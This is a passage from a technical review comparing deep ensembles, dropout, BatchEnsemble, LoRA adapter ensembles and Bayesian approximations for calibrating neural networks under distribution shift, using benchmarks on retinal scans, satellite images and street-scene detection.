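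None of the methods is reliable on the college questions. Each question has four answer choices, so giving each choice a probability of 0.25 would produce an NLL of 1.386. A single adapter scored 1.91 on chemistry and 2.25 on physics, and the ensemble scored 1.40 and 1.50, all worse than uniform guessing. The three Bayesian methods scored between 1.23 and 1.28, only slightly better than guessing. Each subject has only about a hundred test questions, so the small differences in ECE among the Bayesian methods mean little.

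For open-ended questions, Zhang and colleagues measured confidence by how often answers generated with different random samples matched exactly. On TriviaQA, DALorRA was more accurate than BLoB (66.9% against 64.4%) but had a slightly higher ECE (5.2% against 4.5%).

The language models in these tests are old. Llama-3.1-8B dates from July 2024, LLaMA-2-7B from 2023, and BERT, which both ensemble studies used for film reviews, from 2018. The results may not carry over to current leading models, which are far larger and would answer most of these questions correctly. Testing their calibration would require harder questions. LoRA-Ensemble's advantage over the full ensemble grew with model size on the lesion data, but the largest model in that test had only 86 million weights.

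### Training adapters to specialise

Most of these ensembles train every member to answer every example well. Cordero-Encinar, Tyukin and Duncan (2026), in *Soft Specialists*, instead let LoRA adapters divide the examples among themselves. If member i gives the correct answer a probability pᵢ, the loss for that example is

L = −(1/α) ln [(1/M) Σᵢ pᵢ^α]

As α approaches 0, this becomes the average of the members' separate losses, as in the ensembles above. At α = 1, it is the NLL of the averaged prediction. The share of each example's training signal that goes to member i is

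wᵢ = pᵢ^α / Σⱼ pⱼ^α

Members that already answer an example well therefore learn more from it.

Cordero-Encinar and colleagues illustrate the effect with two questions. A generalist gives the correct answer to each a probability of 0.3. Two specialists each give it 0.9 on one question and 0.01 on the other, and each is strong on a different question. Averaging the specialists' probabilities gives 0.455 on both questions and an NLL of 0.79, compared with 1.20 for the generalist. But the specialists' individual losses average 2.36, so ordinary training favors the generalist. In this example, training favors the specialists when α exceeds about 0.56.

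The value of α matters especially for language models because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its words' probabilities. Small differences per word can compound until one member receives nearly all of the training signal, and a lower α reduces this effect. Because a corrupted example mainly affects the adapter that fits it best, the same mechanism could protect most members from bad training data, but only if the members already differ.

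The experiments used Phi-3-mini, Qwen2-1.5B and Nemotron-3-8B. With eight adapters and α = 0.8, members specialised in different subjects of MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, while members trained with α = 0 performed alike. In a separate test with ten adapters, the variance in refusals roughly doubled on borderline prompts (for example, from 0.054 to 0.118 for Phi-3-mini) but barely changed on clearly harmful ones.

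This shows that training can create disagreement where the right response is unclear, but the main experiments did not measure calibration. Specialists could make an ensemble underconfident. In the example with two questions, one specialist assigns the correct answer a probability of 0.9, but the average is 0.455 because the ensemble cannot identify which member is right. Dusenberry and colleagues found that training on the members' separate losses worked better for rank-1 networks, which is another reason to test specialised adapters on unfamiliar data.

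### One pass per member

Adapter ensembles use less memory than a full ensemble but need nearly as much computation. Each member's features differ from the first adapted layer onwards, so every member needs its own pass through the frozen network. An eight-member BERT ensemble needs about 175 billion operations per prediction, whether it is a full ensemble, a LoRA-Ensemble or a singular value ensemble. Turkoglu and colleagues measured inference times of 21.9 milliseconds for each of the two adapter ensembles and 24.8 milliseconds for the full ensemble.

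As with BatchEnsemble, processing the members together can save more time. LoRA-Ensemble with 16 members took 14.8 milliseconds for one image, compared with 83.2 for 16 full models run one after another. Both took roughly half an hour per training epoch on CIFAR-100.

The Bayesian methods need repeated passes too. With ten samples, DALorRA took six to eight times as long to evaluate as one LoRA model, and BLoB took about ten times as long. Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing each random mask with its learned probabilities, which needs only one pass, and report that calibration remained competitive. Turkoglu and colleagues propose distilling an adapter ensemble into a single network, which would make it practical to use an ensemble as the teacher even when the pretrained model is too large to copy.

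## Tests on shifts met in practice

Most of the shifted images discussed so far were ordinary test images that researchers had deliberately corrupted. Blur, noise and artificial fog degrade a picture but don't change the scene or the mix of classes. When a hospital adopts a model trained at another hospital, the cameras and patients differ and the disease may be more or less common, but corruption tests imitate only the change of camera.

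A change in class frequencies can spoil calibration even when every single input looks familiar. Suppose a model gives calibrated probabilities in a place where a share π of patients has a disease. If the disease looks the same elsewhere but its share there is π′, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of disease by a fixed factor:

odds′ = odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

Going from π = 0.2 to π′ = 0.5 multiplies the odds of disease by 4. A scan with a predicted disease probability of 0.5 should now get 0.8, so the model is underconfident. A scan with a predicted probability of 0.2 should now get 0.5, so the model's confidence of 0.8 that this patient is healthy is much too high. Separately trained networks would all make this mistake, and their disagreement would not be expected to increase, because nothing about the scan is unusual. Averaging their predictions therefore does little to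 correct the errors from this part of a natural shift.

### Retinal scans from another country

Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, trained networks to detect diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness, from retinal scans. Experts had graded each scan from 0 (no disease) to 4. The networks had to separate grades 0 and 1 from grades 2 to 4, the grades at which international guidelines call for an eye specialist. The training set held 35,126 American scans, about a fifth of them positive. They tested the networks on 42,670 other American scans and 2,929 scans from India. The Indian scans came from different patients and cameras and were noticeably noisier.

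Two of the methods, Monte Carlo dropout and the rank-1 Bayesian network, are single-model approximations. Band and colleagues' description of the rank-1 network doesn't mention the mixture of four components that served as ensemble members in the original paper, so they may have tested a weaker version. All networks were 50-layer ResNets. The dropout and rank-1 networks averaged five passes, and each ensemble had three networks. Band and colleagues also built ensembles of dropout networks and of rank-1 networks.

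| | Accuracy, US | Accuracy, India | ECE, US | ECE, India | NLL, US | NLL, India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 88.6% | 86.2% | 0.10 | 0.13 | 1.27 | 2.68 |
| Dropout | 90.9% | 86.8% | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 1.07 |
| Rank-1 | 87.7% | 86.2% | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 1.85 |
| Deep ensemble | 90.3% | 87.5% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 1.60 |
| Three dropout networks | 91.6% | 87.6% | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
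| Three rank-1 networks | 89.3% | 88.3% | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.96 |

Dropout is better calibrated than the deep ensemble on American scans but slightly worse on Indian ones. It was similarly worse than the ensemble on strongly corrupted CIFAR-10 images in the 2019 benchmark.

On the Indian scans, every method in the table has a worse NLL than the 0.693 (ln 2) obtained by always giving both classes a probability of 0.5, although each method is right about 87% of the time. The networks must therefore be assigning extremely high probabilities to the wrong class when they make mistakes. Their predictions were also generally more confident on the Indian scans than on the American ones. When Band and colleagues used entropy to pick out the Indian scans, the AUROC was 0.376 for dropout, 0.417 for the deep ensemble and 0.443 for the rank-1 network, all below the 0.5 of random guessing.

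The usual score for such diagnostic models would not have revealed any of this. It is also an area under a curve (AUC), but this one measures how well the predicted probability ranks diseased eyes above healthy ones. It was higher in India than in the United States for every method (94.2% against 90.3% for the deep ensemble). Nearly all methods also met the British health service's standard of 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity on Indian scans, whereas only dropout, alone or in an ensemble, met it on American ones. A hospital that checked only this ranking score could easily conclude that the model had performed well after the move.

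### Sending the least certain cases to a doctor

A clinic might use a model's uncertainty to decide which scans a doctor should check. To test this use, Band and colleagues sort the scans by the entropy of the averaged prediction, refer the most uncertain share τ to a doctor, and measure the model's accuracy on the rest. Repeating this for every τ from 0 to 1 gives the referral curve. The curve rises if the model tends to be uncertain where it is wrong. The clinic can read off what share of scans its doctors must check to reach, say, 95% accuracy on the others.

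Only the ranking of scans by confidence matters for this curve, so a badly calibrated model can have a good one. For example, a model might make half of its predictions with a confidence of 0.99 and get 90% of them right, and make the other half with a confidence of 0.95 and get 60% right. Its ECE is high, at 0.22, but referring the less confident half raises accuracy from 75% to 90%. A model that is right 75% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.75 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help choose whom to refer. Temperature scaling can't improve the referral curve of a single two-class network because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

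The next table shows accuracy on the Indian scans that remain after referral. The last two columns, calculated from these accuracies, give the share of all errors that are referred to a doctor when half the scans are referred. Random referral would catch 50% of errors.

| | None referred | 50% referred | 70% referred | Errors caught at 50%, India | Errors caught at 50%, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
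| One network | 86.2% | 87.6% | 85.4% | 55% | 82% |
| Dropout | 86.8% | 88.1% | 88.2% | 55% | 86% |
| Rank-1 | 86.2% | 91.4% | 89.5% | 69% | 81% |
| Deep ensemble | 87.5% | 92.4% | 90.1% | 70% | 86% |
| Three dropout networks | 87.6% | 88.0% | 87.7% | 52% | 87% |
| Three rank-1 networks | 88.3% | 93.5% | 93.8% | 72% | 86% |

Dropout's uncertainty identifies errors as well as the deep ensemble's on American scans, but hardly better than chance on Indian scans, where combining three dropout networks doesn't help. The rank-1 network has a higher ECE than dropout on the Indian scans (0.11 against 0.09) but catches far more errors, so in real data a network can be less well calibrated than another and still rank its errors better.

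Band and colleagues conclude that, for most methods, referring the Indian scans by uncertainty is no better than referring them at random. They base this on the AUC of the remaining scans, which for the deep ensemble falls from 94.2% to 67.4% when 70% of scans go to a doctor. Their conclusion seems too harsh on the ensemble and the rank-1 network, since referring half the scans clearly raises the accuracy of both on the rest. However, accuracy falls again as the share referred rises from 50% to 70%, so the most confident 30% of predictions contain a higher proportion of errors than the most confident half. A rule that refers the least confident scans first would have to refer more than 70% of them to catch those errors.

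Stochastic variational inference (SVI), which had been hard to get working on larger datasets in 2019, did surprisingly well here. Its accuracy was only 84.1% without referral but reached 92.7% when 70% of cases were referred, higher than for any other method in the table except the three rank-1 networks.

### More severe disease than in training

For a second test, the researchers trained on the 33,545 scans left after removing grades 3 and 4, and tested on 3,524 scans with only those grades. A clinic might face this situation because severe cases are rare. A network that recognises moderate disease should recognise severe disease more easily, although some signs, such as bleeding inside the eye, appear only in advanced cases.

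For the networks in the last two columns of the table, the researchers used some shifted validation scans to choose settings such as the learning rate. They did not train on those scans.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy, 50% referred | Accuracy, shifted tuning | ECE, shifted tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 74.4% | 0.23 | 93.2% | 81.5% | 0.15 |
| Dropout | 86.4% | 0.06 | 99.5% | 87.5% | 0.06 |
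| Rank-1 | 67.5% | 0.22 | 82.6% | 67.5% | 0.22 |
| Deep ensemble | 74.5% | 0.15 | 89.8% | 83.1% | 0.07 |
| Three dropout networks | 87.4% | 0.03 | 99.4% | 89.2% | 0.02 |
| Three rank-1 networks | 69.7% | 0.12 | 81.6% | 69.7% | 0.12 |

With ordinary tuning, dropout beats the deep ensemble by a wide margin on accuracy, calibration and referral. Training with dropout seems to have produced a better network, and averaging over masks is probably not the main reason for the gap. On the familiar grades, dropout was already much better at telling diseased from healthy eyes, with an AUC of 89.2% compared with 82.0% for one ordinary network and 85.1% for the ensemble. A dropout-trained network with its masks off at test time would have settled the question, but the benchmark doesn't include one.

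ECE is also a strange measure on this test set, because every patient in it is ill. A model that always diagnosed disease with complete certainty would have 100% accuracy and an ECE of zero, so any method that leans towards diagnosing disease gets a better score. The training loss already pushes all the networks towards that diagnosis, since it gives more weight to the rarer class.

Tuning on shifted scans nearly removes dropout's lead in calibration, leaving it with an ECE of 0.06 against the deep ensemble's 0.07. Tuning also closes the accuracy gap on the Indian scans. Accuracy averaged over all referral rates rises from 88.9% to 90.8% for dropout but barely changes for the deep ensemble, from 91.0% to 90.7%. The researchers had set aside only 733 Indian scans for validation in that test, so a few hundred labelled examples from a new clinic may well matter more than the choice between dropout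 and an ensemble of three.

### Satellite images under simulated cloud

Lehmann and colleagues simulated corruptions that satellites encounter in practice, including cloud with its shadow, sensor noise, and blur from the satellite's motion. They froze the weights of 16 image encoders, 15 of them pretrained, and trained a linear classifier on each one's features for four sets of satellite and aerial images. Cloud cover ranged from about 20% of the image to all of it. The encoders' mean accuracy fell from 84% on clear images to 34% under medium cloud and 15% under the heaviest.

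As described earlier, temperature scaling did not help when the temperature was fitted on 400 clear images. The most relevant test for single-model approximations used ensembles of five linear classifiers on the same frozen encoder, which resemble the separate heads that Havasi and colleagues tested. Averaged over the 15 pretrained encoders, these ensembles lowered ECE under medium cloud by only 0.024, from about 0.33 to 0.30. Under the heaviest cloud, they made calibration worse for six of the 15. Even the gain under medium cloud may not come from averaging, because the researchers used a different optimiser for the ensemble's classifiers than for the single one. Since all five classifiers receive the same features, the result does not show how ensembles of separately trained encoders would perform.

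They also replaced the linear classifier with a Gaussian process. With the linear kernel they chose, this is essentially a Bayesian last layer, whose uncertainty grows for unfamiliar features. Under heavy cloud, the Gaussian process roughly halved the signed ECE (mean confidence minus mean accuracy, which is positive for an overconfident model) at similar accuracy. But on clear images it tripled the ordinary ECE, from 0.036 to 0.108. If the model was underconfident on clear images, some of the improvement under cloud may reflect lower confidence everywhere, as probably happened with several ensembles on ImageNet-R.

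Withholding the least confident 10% of predictions improved the single classifiers' accuracy on clear images, but the gain shrank to nothing as the corruption grew, much as referral failed for dropout on the Indian scans. A user also could not have chosen a reliable encoder in advance, because the encoders' order by ECE on clear images had almost no relation to their order under medium cloud (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order).

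For comparison with real shifts, Lehmann and colleagues cite EarthShift, a benchmark with new regions, sensors and time periods, on which models lost roughly 15 to 20% of their performance. EarthShift measures accuracy but not calibration. Lehmann and colleagues also examined 152 papers on foundation models for satellite data and found none that reported a calibration score.

### Detecting objects in another city

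A self-driving car's detector predicts a variable number of boxes, each with a class, a position and a size, which makes its predictions much harder to average. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) compared a single detector, six dropout passes and an ensemble of six detectors on street scenes from the nuScenes dataset. They combined the predictions by grouping nearby boxes of the same class and averaging each group.

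On familiar data, grouping the boxes from several dropout passes or ensemble members made the camera-based detector worse. Its calibration error, the gap between confidence and the share of boxes that match a real object, rose from 8.6% to 9.5% with dropout and 9.1% with the ensemble. Its detection score fell from 38.3 to 36.9 with dropout and 33.2 with the ensemble. The single detector predicted the variance of its own position estimates, and the average gap between the stated and actual coverage of its intervals was 4.4%. The gap was 36% with dropout and 29% with the ensemble. Beemelmanns and colleagues attribute the worse results to the grouping, which merges neighbouring traffic cones or barriers in crowded scenes. Raising the number of passes or detectors to 12 didn't help. These results reflect the difficulty of matching boxes more than the quality of the individual passes or detectors.

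The tests under shift leave out both dropout and the ensemble, so they can't rank the two. Instead they compare ways of correcting a single detector's confidence. One of them makes the temperature depend on the input:

T(z) = T × [1 + γ tanh(s · d(z))]

Here z is the feature vector of a detected object, and d(z) measures how common such features were in training, relative to the average on the calibration data. Fitting determines T and s, and γ = 0.2 keeps the adjustment within 20%. Unlike ordinary temperature scaling, this method can lower confidence more for unfamiliar objects than for familiar ones. It needs only one pass through the detector.

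The researchers applied the same idea to isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from confidence to observed accuracy. They tested on simulated damage such as snow, fog and darkness. They also trained and calibrated a detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore.

| Calibration error, camera | Simulated corruptions | Boston to Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 13.0% | 10.1% |
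| Temperature scaling | 10.3% | 8.5% |
| Temperature scaling with feature density | 9.7% | 8.0% |
| Isotonic regression | 7.4% | 5.1% |
| Isotonic regression with feature density | 7.2% | 3.6% |

Adding feature density to isotonic regression cut the error by 3% on the corruptions but by 29% in the new city. With a single pair of cities, the difference could be luck, but it illustrates how artificial shifts can understate a method's value as well as overstate it.

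### Where the order on corrupted images holds

Training networks separately remains useful in the retinal tests. Band and colleagues built ensembles from six types of network, and under both shifts the ensemble's ECE was never higher than that of a single network of the same type. When Gustafsson and colleagues moved from computer-generated to real street scenes, the ensemble also did better than dropout.

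The ranking of dropout and the deep ensemble is much less stable. On corrupted images, the ensemble usually leads when the shift is strong. On the Indian scans, it leads slightly on ECE and clearly on referral, but dropout has the better NLL. On severe disease, dropout is better on accuracy, ECE and NLL, and tuning with shifted data narrows these gaps but does not close them. Rank-1 networks, which nearly matched deep ensembles on corrupted photographs, are barely better calibrated than an ordinary network in either retinal test.

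None of these three studies includes BatchEnsemble, MIMO, Packed-Ensembles or Masksembles. The closest evidence for MIMO and Packed-Ensembles comes from tests on ImageNetV2, which contains newly collected photographs, and ImageNet-R, which includes drawings and sculptures. For BatchEnsemble, the closest evidence comes from tabular datasets with their extreme rows held out. Neither kind of test changes the population, equipment and class frequencies together, as moving to a new hospital can.

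## What accounts for the differences between methods

Calibration may differ between methods because some produce more varied members than others. The sixth column of this table shows the ratio of each method's mutual information to that of separately trained or separately fine-tuned networks in the same test.

| Method | Members share | Members differ in | Passes per prediction | Extra weights | Relative mutual information | Shifts tested |
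|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Nothing | All weights | M | M − 1 networks | 100% | Corruptions, retinal scans, street scenes, tables |
| Dropout | All weights | Random mask | One per mask | None | 50% | Corruptions, retinal scans, street scenes, tables |
| BatchEnsemble | Weight matrices | Two vectors per layer | M, in one batch | 1–10%, more in narrow networks | 5% (Gaussian start), 123% (random signs) | Corruptions, tables |
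| Rank-1 network | Weight matrices | Random vectors | M or more | Slightly more than BatchEnsemble | – | Corruptions, retinal scans |
| MIMO | Middle layers | Inputs, outputs and the units they come to use | 1 | Under 0.1% | – | Corruptions, new photographs, drawings |
| Packed-Ensembles | Only the input | All weights, in narrower networks | 1 | About none at the usual setting | – | Corruptions, drawings |
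| Masksembles | Weights where masks overlap | Fixed mask | M | None to 130% | – | Corruptions, drawings |
| Hydra (distillation) | Body | Output heads | 1, plus the heads | 13 networks' worth for 50 heads | 7% | Moved and rotated images |
| LoRA-Ensemble | Pretrained weights | Low-rank matrices | M | 12% for 16 members | – | Corruptions |
| Singular value ensemble | Pretrained directions | Singular values | M | 1% for 8 members | 6% | Corruptions |

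A dash means that none of the studies discussed so far reports both numbers. The figures for dropout and for BatchEnsemble with Gaussian initialization come from heavily corrupted images, while the others come from ordinary images, so only large differences are meaningful.

Diversity predicts calibration only roughly. On corrupted CIFAR-10, dropout fell between a single network and the deep ensemble in both diversity and calibration. BatchEnsemble, whose members were nearly identical, was calibrated much like a single network. But the singular value ensemble had very little diversity and was still better calibrated under corruption than fully fine-tuned copies.

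### How many separate networks a method is worth

Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, introduced a common scale for cheap ensembles. The deep ensemble equivalent of a method is the size of the deep ensemble that performs equally well:

DEE(k) = the smallest l ≥ 1 for which NLL*(l separate networks) ≤ NLL*(k samples of the method)

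NLL* is the NLL at the best temperature, so it excludes improvements that temperature scaling could also provide. The researchers chose the temperature on one half of the test set, scored the other half, and averaged over several random splits. They then expressed each method's NLL* as an equivalent number of separate networks, interpolating between whole numbers. On ImageNet, for example, 50 snapshots of one network's weights had an NLL* of 0.830, slightly worse than the 0.823 of five separate networks, so the snapshots were equivalent to 4.2 networks.

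These are the values for 100 samples on CIFAR, as ranges over the architectures tested:

| Method | Source of the members | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Random masks | 1.1–1.4 | 1.1–1.5 |
| Variational inference | A learned variance for each weight | 1.3–2.6 | 1.5–2.4 |
| SWAG | A Gaussian fitted to weights from late in training | 2.0–4.6 | 3.6–6.0 |
| Snapshot ensemble | Weights saved as the learning rate repeatedly rises and falls | 17–100 | 6–27 |

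A hundred dropout passes work less well than two separately trained networks. Snapshots do better than dropout, probably because each rise in the learning rate can push the network into a different low-loss region. This agrees with Fort and colleagues' explanation of why separate training helps. Each snapshot took 40 epochs, compared with 300 or 400 for a separate network, but the user has to store and run every snapshot.

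The scale provides limited evidence about shift because Ashukha and colleagues used only ordinary test images. The log-likelihood at the best temperature also had a correlation above 0.95 with accuracy. They did not test BatchEnsemble, MIMO or the later methods.

One of their results also shows that ensemble members don't need different weights. They averaged a single ResNet-50's predictions over 50 randomly cropped and flipped versions of each ImageNet picture. Its NLL* fell from 0.938 to 0.805, the same as for ten separate networks that each saw only the central crop. Different crops of a picture evidently provide useful variety too. Combining the two sources of variety helps more than either alone, since 50 separate networks improved from 0.788 to 0.739 when each received its own random crop.

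### Whether disagreement is a separate warning

The usual argument for ensembles is that members disagree more on unfamiliar inputs, which warns the user in a way that one network cannot. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested this by splitting an ensemble's uncertainty into two parts:

U(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ U(pₘ) + Var, with U(p) = 1 − Σₖ p(k)²

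The first part is the members' average uncertainty about their own predictions, and Var is the variance between members, summed over the classes. For the three members that gave class A probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.15, the first part is 0.177 and Var is 0.268, for a total of 0.444 (the last digit differs because of rounding).

The researchers trained five networks per architecture, using ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, and tested them on corrupted images and on newly collected images of the same classes. As expected, the variance among the networks' predictions was higher on the shifted images. The researchers then compared shifted and unshifted images for which the individual networks had the same average uncertainty. The variance was almost the same, and the remaining differences were a few percentage points or not statistically significant. Overall variance had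 risen because the shifted sets contained more images about which the networks were individually uncertain.

The variance still lowers the ensemble's confidence and improves its Brier score. But a single network's uncertainty predicts, on average, how much an ensemble would lower the confidence, so in principle one network could learn to make the same adjustment. This result is about averages and known classes, so disagreement might still identify particular images that one network would miss. Abe and colleagues advise caution in treating disagreement as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. In an appendix, they show that exact Bayesian inference does give more variance on unfamiliar inputs after the same kind of adjustment.

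More disagreement among ensemble members isn't always better, either. Abe (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, examined nearly 600 ensembles and found that encouraging disagreement among large networks often made the ensemble worse, while discouraging it often did no harm. The paper recommends building ensembles from more powerful members even if they are less diverse. By contrast, *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration* (2020) found that training each member on differently altered images, mixed with some unaltered ones, improved accuracy and calibration on both familiar and shifted data. The altered images may have made each member more robust by itself, so this improvement need not come from disagreement.

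### One larger network instead of several

Abe and colleagues also tested whether a larger network could replace an ensemble. They compared an ensemble of four 18-layer ResNets with one wider network that performed equally well, with Brier scores of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set. Both improved on a single ResNet for largely the same images. The correlation between their per-image improvements was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1, about as high as between two equally good ensembles or two equally good single networks.

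The next test was larger, covering 137 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 78 on ImageNet. When the researchers plotted each network's error on familiar data against its error on shifted data, the points lay close to a line. A method is "effectively robust" if its error on shifted data is lower than this line predicts. Deep ensembles and ensembles that mixed architectures lay on the same line as single networks. The researchers report the same for dropout, BatchEnsemble and MIMO. Ensembles showed no advantage on NLL or the Brier score either.

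Calibration was harder to test this way because a network's ECE on familiar data was a poor predictor of its ECE under shift. Abe and colleagues used a related measure, the square root of the mean squared gap between confidence and accuracy. On this measure, ensembles were no better calibrated under shift than single networks with similar calibration on familiar data.

Adding weights to a network does not necessarily give it an ensemble's calibration. Doubling a network's width did not improve calibration in the 2019 benchmark or on corrupted ImageNet images. On corrupted CIFAR images, four half-width networks were much better calibrated than one full-width network of about the same total size, so the number of weights can't be the whole explanation. Abe and colleagues show that a single network can match an ensemble if it performs as well on familiar data, but they acknowledge that training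 such a network isn't always straightforward. They still recommend ensembling as a reliable way to improve a given network.

### Averaging lowers confidence

A simpler explanation is that averaging corrects overconfidence. Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, measure this for two classes with the score

D(p) = E[(y − p)² − p(1 − p)]

where p is the predicted probability of class A, and y is 1 if A is correct and 0 otherwise. D is zero for a calibrated model, positive for a generally overconfident one and negative for a generally underconfident one. For an equally weighted ensemble,

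D(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ D(pₘ) − 2 × (variance between the members' probabilities)

Averaging therefore always lowers D when members differ. If every member is perfectly calibrated, the average must be underconfident.

Suppose two ensemble members always predict with confidence 0.8, are each right 80% of the time, and make their mistakes independently. They agree on 68% of the inputs, and when they agree they are right 94% of the time (0.64 / 0.68). Their average confidence on those inputs is still only 0.8, because averaging does not count their agreement as additional evidence.

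The order of averaging and temperature scaling therefore matters. Rahaman and Thiery compared the possibilities on ordinary CIFAR-100 images:

| | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 70.8% | 9.8% | 1.17 |
| One network, temperature-scaled | 70.8% | 2.1% | 1.07 |
| Ensemble | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.782 |
| Ensemble of temperature-scaled networks | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.859 |
| Ensemble, temperature-scaled after averaging | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.770 |

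Temperature-scaling each network before averaging makes the ensemble's calibration much worse, while scaling the average improves it. Fitting one shared temperature for all members, chosen so that their average is calibrated, works about as well, and Fredsgaard and Schmidt confirmed this in 2025. A single scaled network has a lower ECE than any of the ensembles. The ensemble's remaining advantage is its accuracy, which also gives it a much better NLL.

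Averaging can also worsen calibration when the networks are not trained separately. Rahaman and Thiery trained dropout networks with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels and tends to make networks underconfident. On CIFAR-100, single masked networks had an ECE of 4.9%, and averaging 20 of them raised it to 9.1%. Similarly, in the adapter results, a single model with tuned singular values was already well calibrated on CIFAR-100, and ensembling made calibration slightly worse.

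Rahaman and Thiery also tested one kind of shift by adding Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 test images. They had trained the networks with mixup on only 1,000 images. The ECE was 6.6% for single networks, 15.1% for the ensemble and 1.7% for the ensemble with a temperature fitted after averaging. Unlike in the 2019 benchmark, the correction still worked on shifted data. The noise lowered accuracy by only five or six percentage points, so a severe shift might have given a different result. On clean images, they also found that overconfidence grew as test images became less similar to the training data, with or without mixup.

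### Ensembles trained on altered images

Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration*, studied the same interaction in larger experiments, combining mixup with BatchEnsemble, dropout and deep ensembles. They also proposed a selective version that measures calibration after every epoch and applies mixup only to classes on which the network is overconfident. This version applied mixup to cats and dogs in most epochs but rarely to cars and ships.

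A third technique, AugMix, combines several altered versions of one image and keeps the original label. The next table gives results as percentages for a Wide ResNet 28-10 with four members.

| | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-10-C ECE | CIFAR-10-C accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE | CIFAR-100-C ECE | CIFAR-100-C accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchEnsemble | 1.8 | 12.9 | 77.5 | 2.8 | 19.1 | 54.1 |
| with mixup | 6.4 | 9.3 | 80.0 | 9.7 | 8.8 | 59.3 |
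| with selective mixup | 1.2 | 9.7 | 81.1 | 2.3 | 8.9 | 59.7 |
| with AugMix | 1.0 | 2.6 | 89.5 | 3.0 | 7.1 | 67.1 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.8 | 9.8 | 76.8 | 2.1 | 13.8 | 54.1 |
| with mixup | 6.2 | 8.0 | 83.3 | 9.4 | 8.9 | 61.0 |
| with selective mixup | 1.9 | 4.4 | 83.0 | 5.2 | 8.6 | 59.2 |
| with AugMix | 0.6 | 3.3 | 89.5 | 5.1 | 6.7 | 68.2 |

The harm in the paper's title occurs only on ordinary images, where mixup makes both BatchEnsemble and the deep ensemble underconfident. Mixup improves their calibration on corrupted images, where they would otherwise be overconfident. Combining ordinary mixup with an ensemble is therefore a poor choice when only familiar data is expected, unless a temperature fitted after averaging corrects the result, but it may be an improvement under severe shift. Selective mixup keeps most of the benefit on corrupted images. It avoids the harm on ordinary images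 for BatchEnsemble, but only partly for the deep ensemble.

BatchEnsemble's calibration is much closer to the deep ensemble's when both are trained with AugMix. With standard training, BatchEnsemble's ECE is 3.1 percentage points higher than the deep ensemble's on CIFAR-10-C and 5.3 points higher on CIFAR-100-C. With AugMix, it is 0.7 points lower on CIFAR-10-C and only 0.4 points higher on CIFAR-100-C. AugMix also improves calibration far more than replacing BatchEnsemble with a deep ensemble does. Nam and colleagues' distillation results also suggested that the training inputs matter.

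The appendix also complicates the earlier explanation of why BatchEnsemble members sometimes become nearly identical. Wen, Jerfel and colleagues used only Gaussian starting values, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, and state that they kept the settings of the original BatchEnsemble model. This makes it more likely that the original experiments didn't use random signs. If so, the diverse members reported in 2020 and the near-identical ones reported later came from the same kind of starting values, so starting values alone can't explain why the studies disagree.

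### Whether a better Bayesian approximation would help

Dropout, rank-1 networks and some of the adapter methods approximate Bayesian inference. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) found in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* that a more exact approximation can do much worse under shift, which suggests that these methods' weaknesses don't come from a poor approximation.

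*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to draw weights from the posterior. This method moves through the space of weights by following the gradient of the posterior density. It would give exact samples if it could run forever, but it takes far too much computation for most purposes. Even small networks needed several hours on eight processors.

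A Bayesian 20-layer ResNet was over five percentage points more accurate than an ordinarily trained one on familiar CIFAR-10 images, but 25 points less accurate on heavily pixelated images (44% against 69%). One Bayesian version of a smaller network, trained on handwritten digits, was no more accurate than guessing under fog or changed brightness, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90%. None of these comparisons measured calibration.

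Some pixels, such as those in the corners of the digit images, are black in every training image. The network multiplies their value, zero, by a weight, so the training data contain no information about that weight. Its posterior is therefore the same as its prior, and Bayesian inference draws the weight at random from it. This is harmless until noise makes the corner pixels non-zero. If 100 such pixels take the value 0.5 and the prior standard deviation of each weight is 0.1, they add a random amount with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5² × 0.1²) = 0.5 to a hidden unit's input.

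Ordinary training with weight decay avoids this problem because weights that don't help fit the data shrink towards zero. Without weight decay, they would stay at their random starting values. A deep ensemble averages networks trained with weight decay, and dropout modifies the same kind of training, so both mostly avoid the problem.

Izmailov and colleagues prove more generally that if some weighted sum of the inputs is constant throughout the training data, the posterior equals the prior in that direction, and the Bayesian average becomes sensitive to any test input that changes the sum. In convolutional networks, the same applies to the small image patches that the first layer processes. Noise easily breaks such regularities, while shifting or rotating an image mostly preserves them. Consistent with this, the Bayesian networks suffered most from noise and did comparatively well on shifted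 and rotated digits.

The researchers reduced the problem by changing the prior for the first layer's weights to

p(w) = N(0, αΣ + εI)

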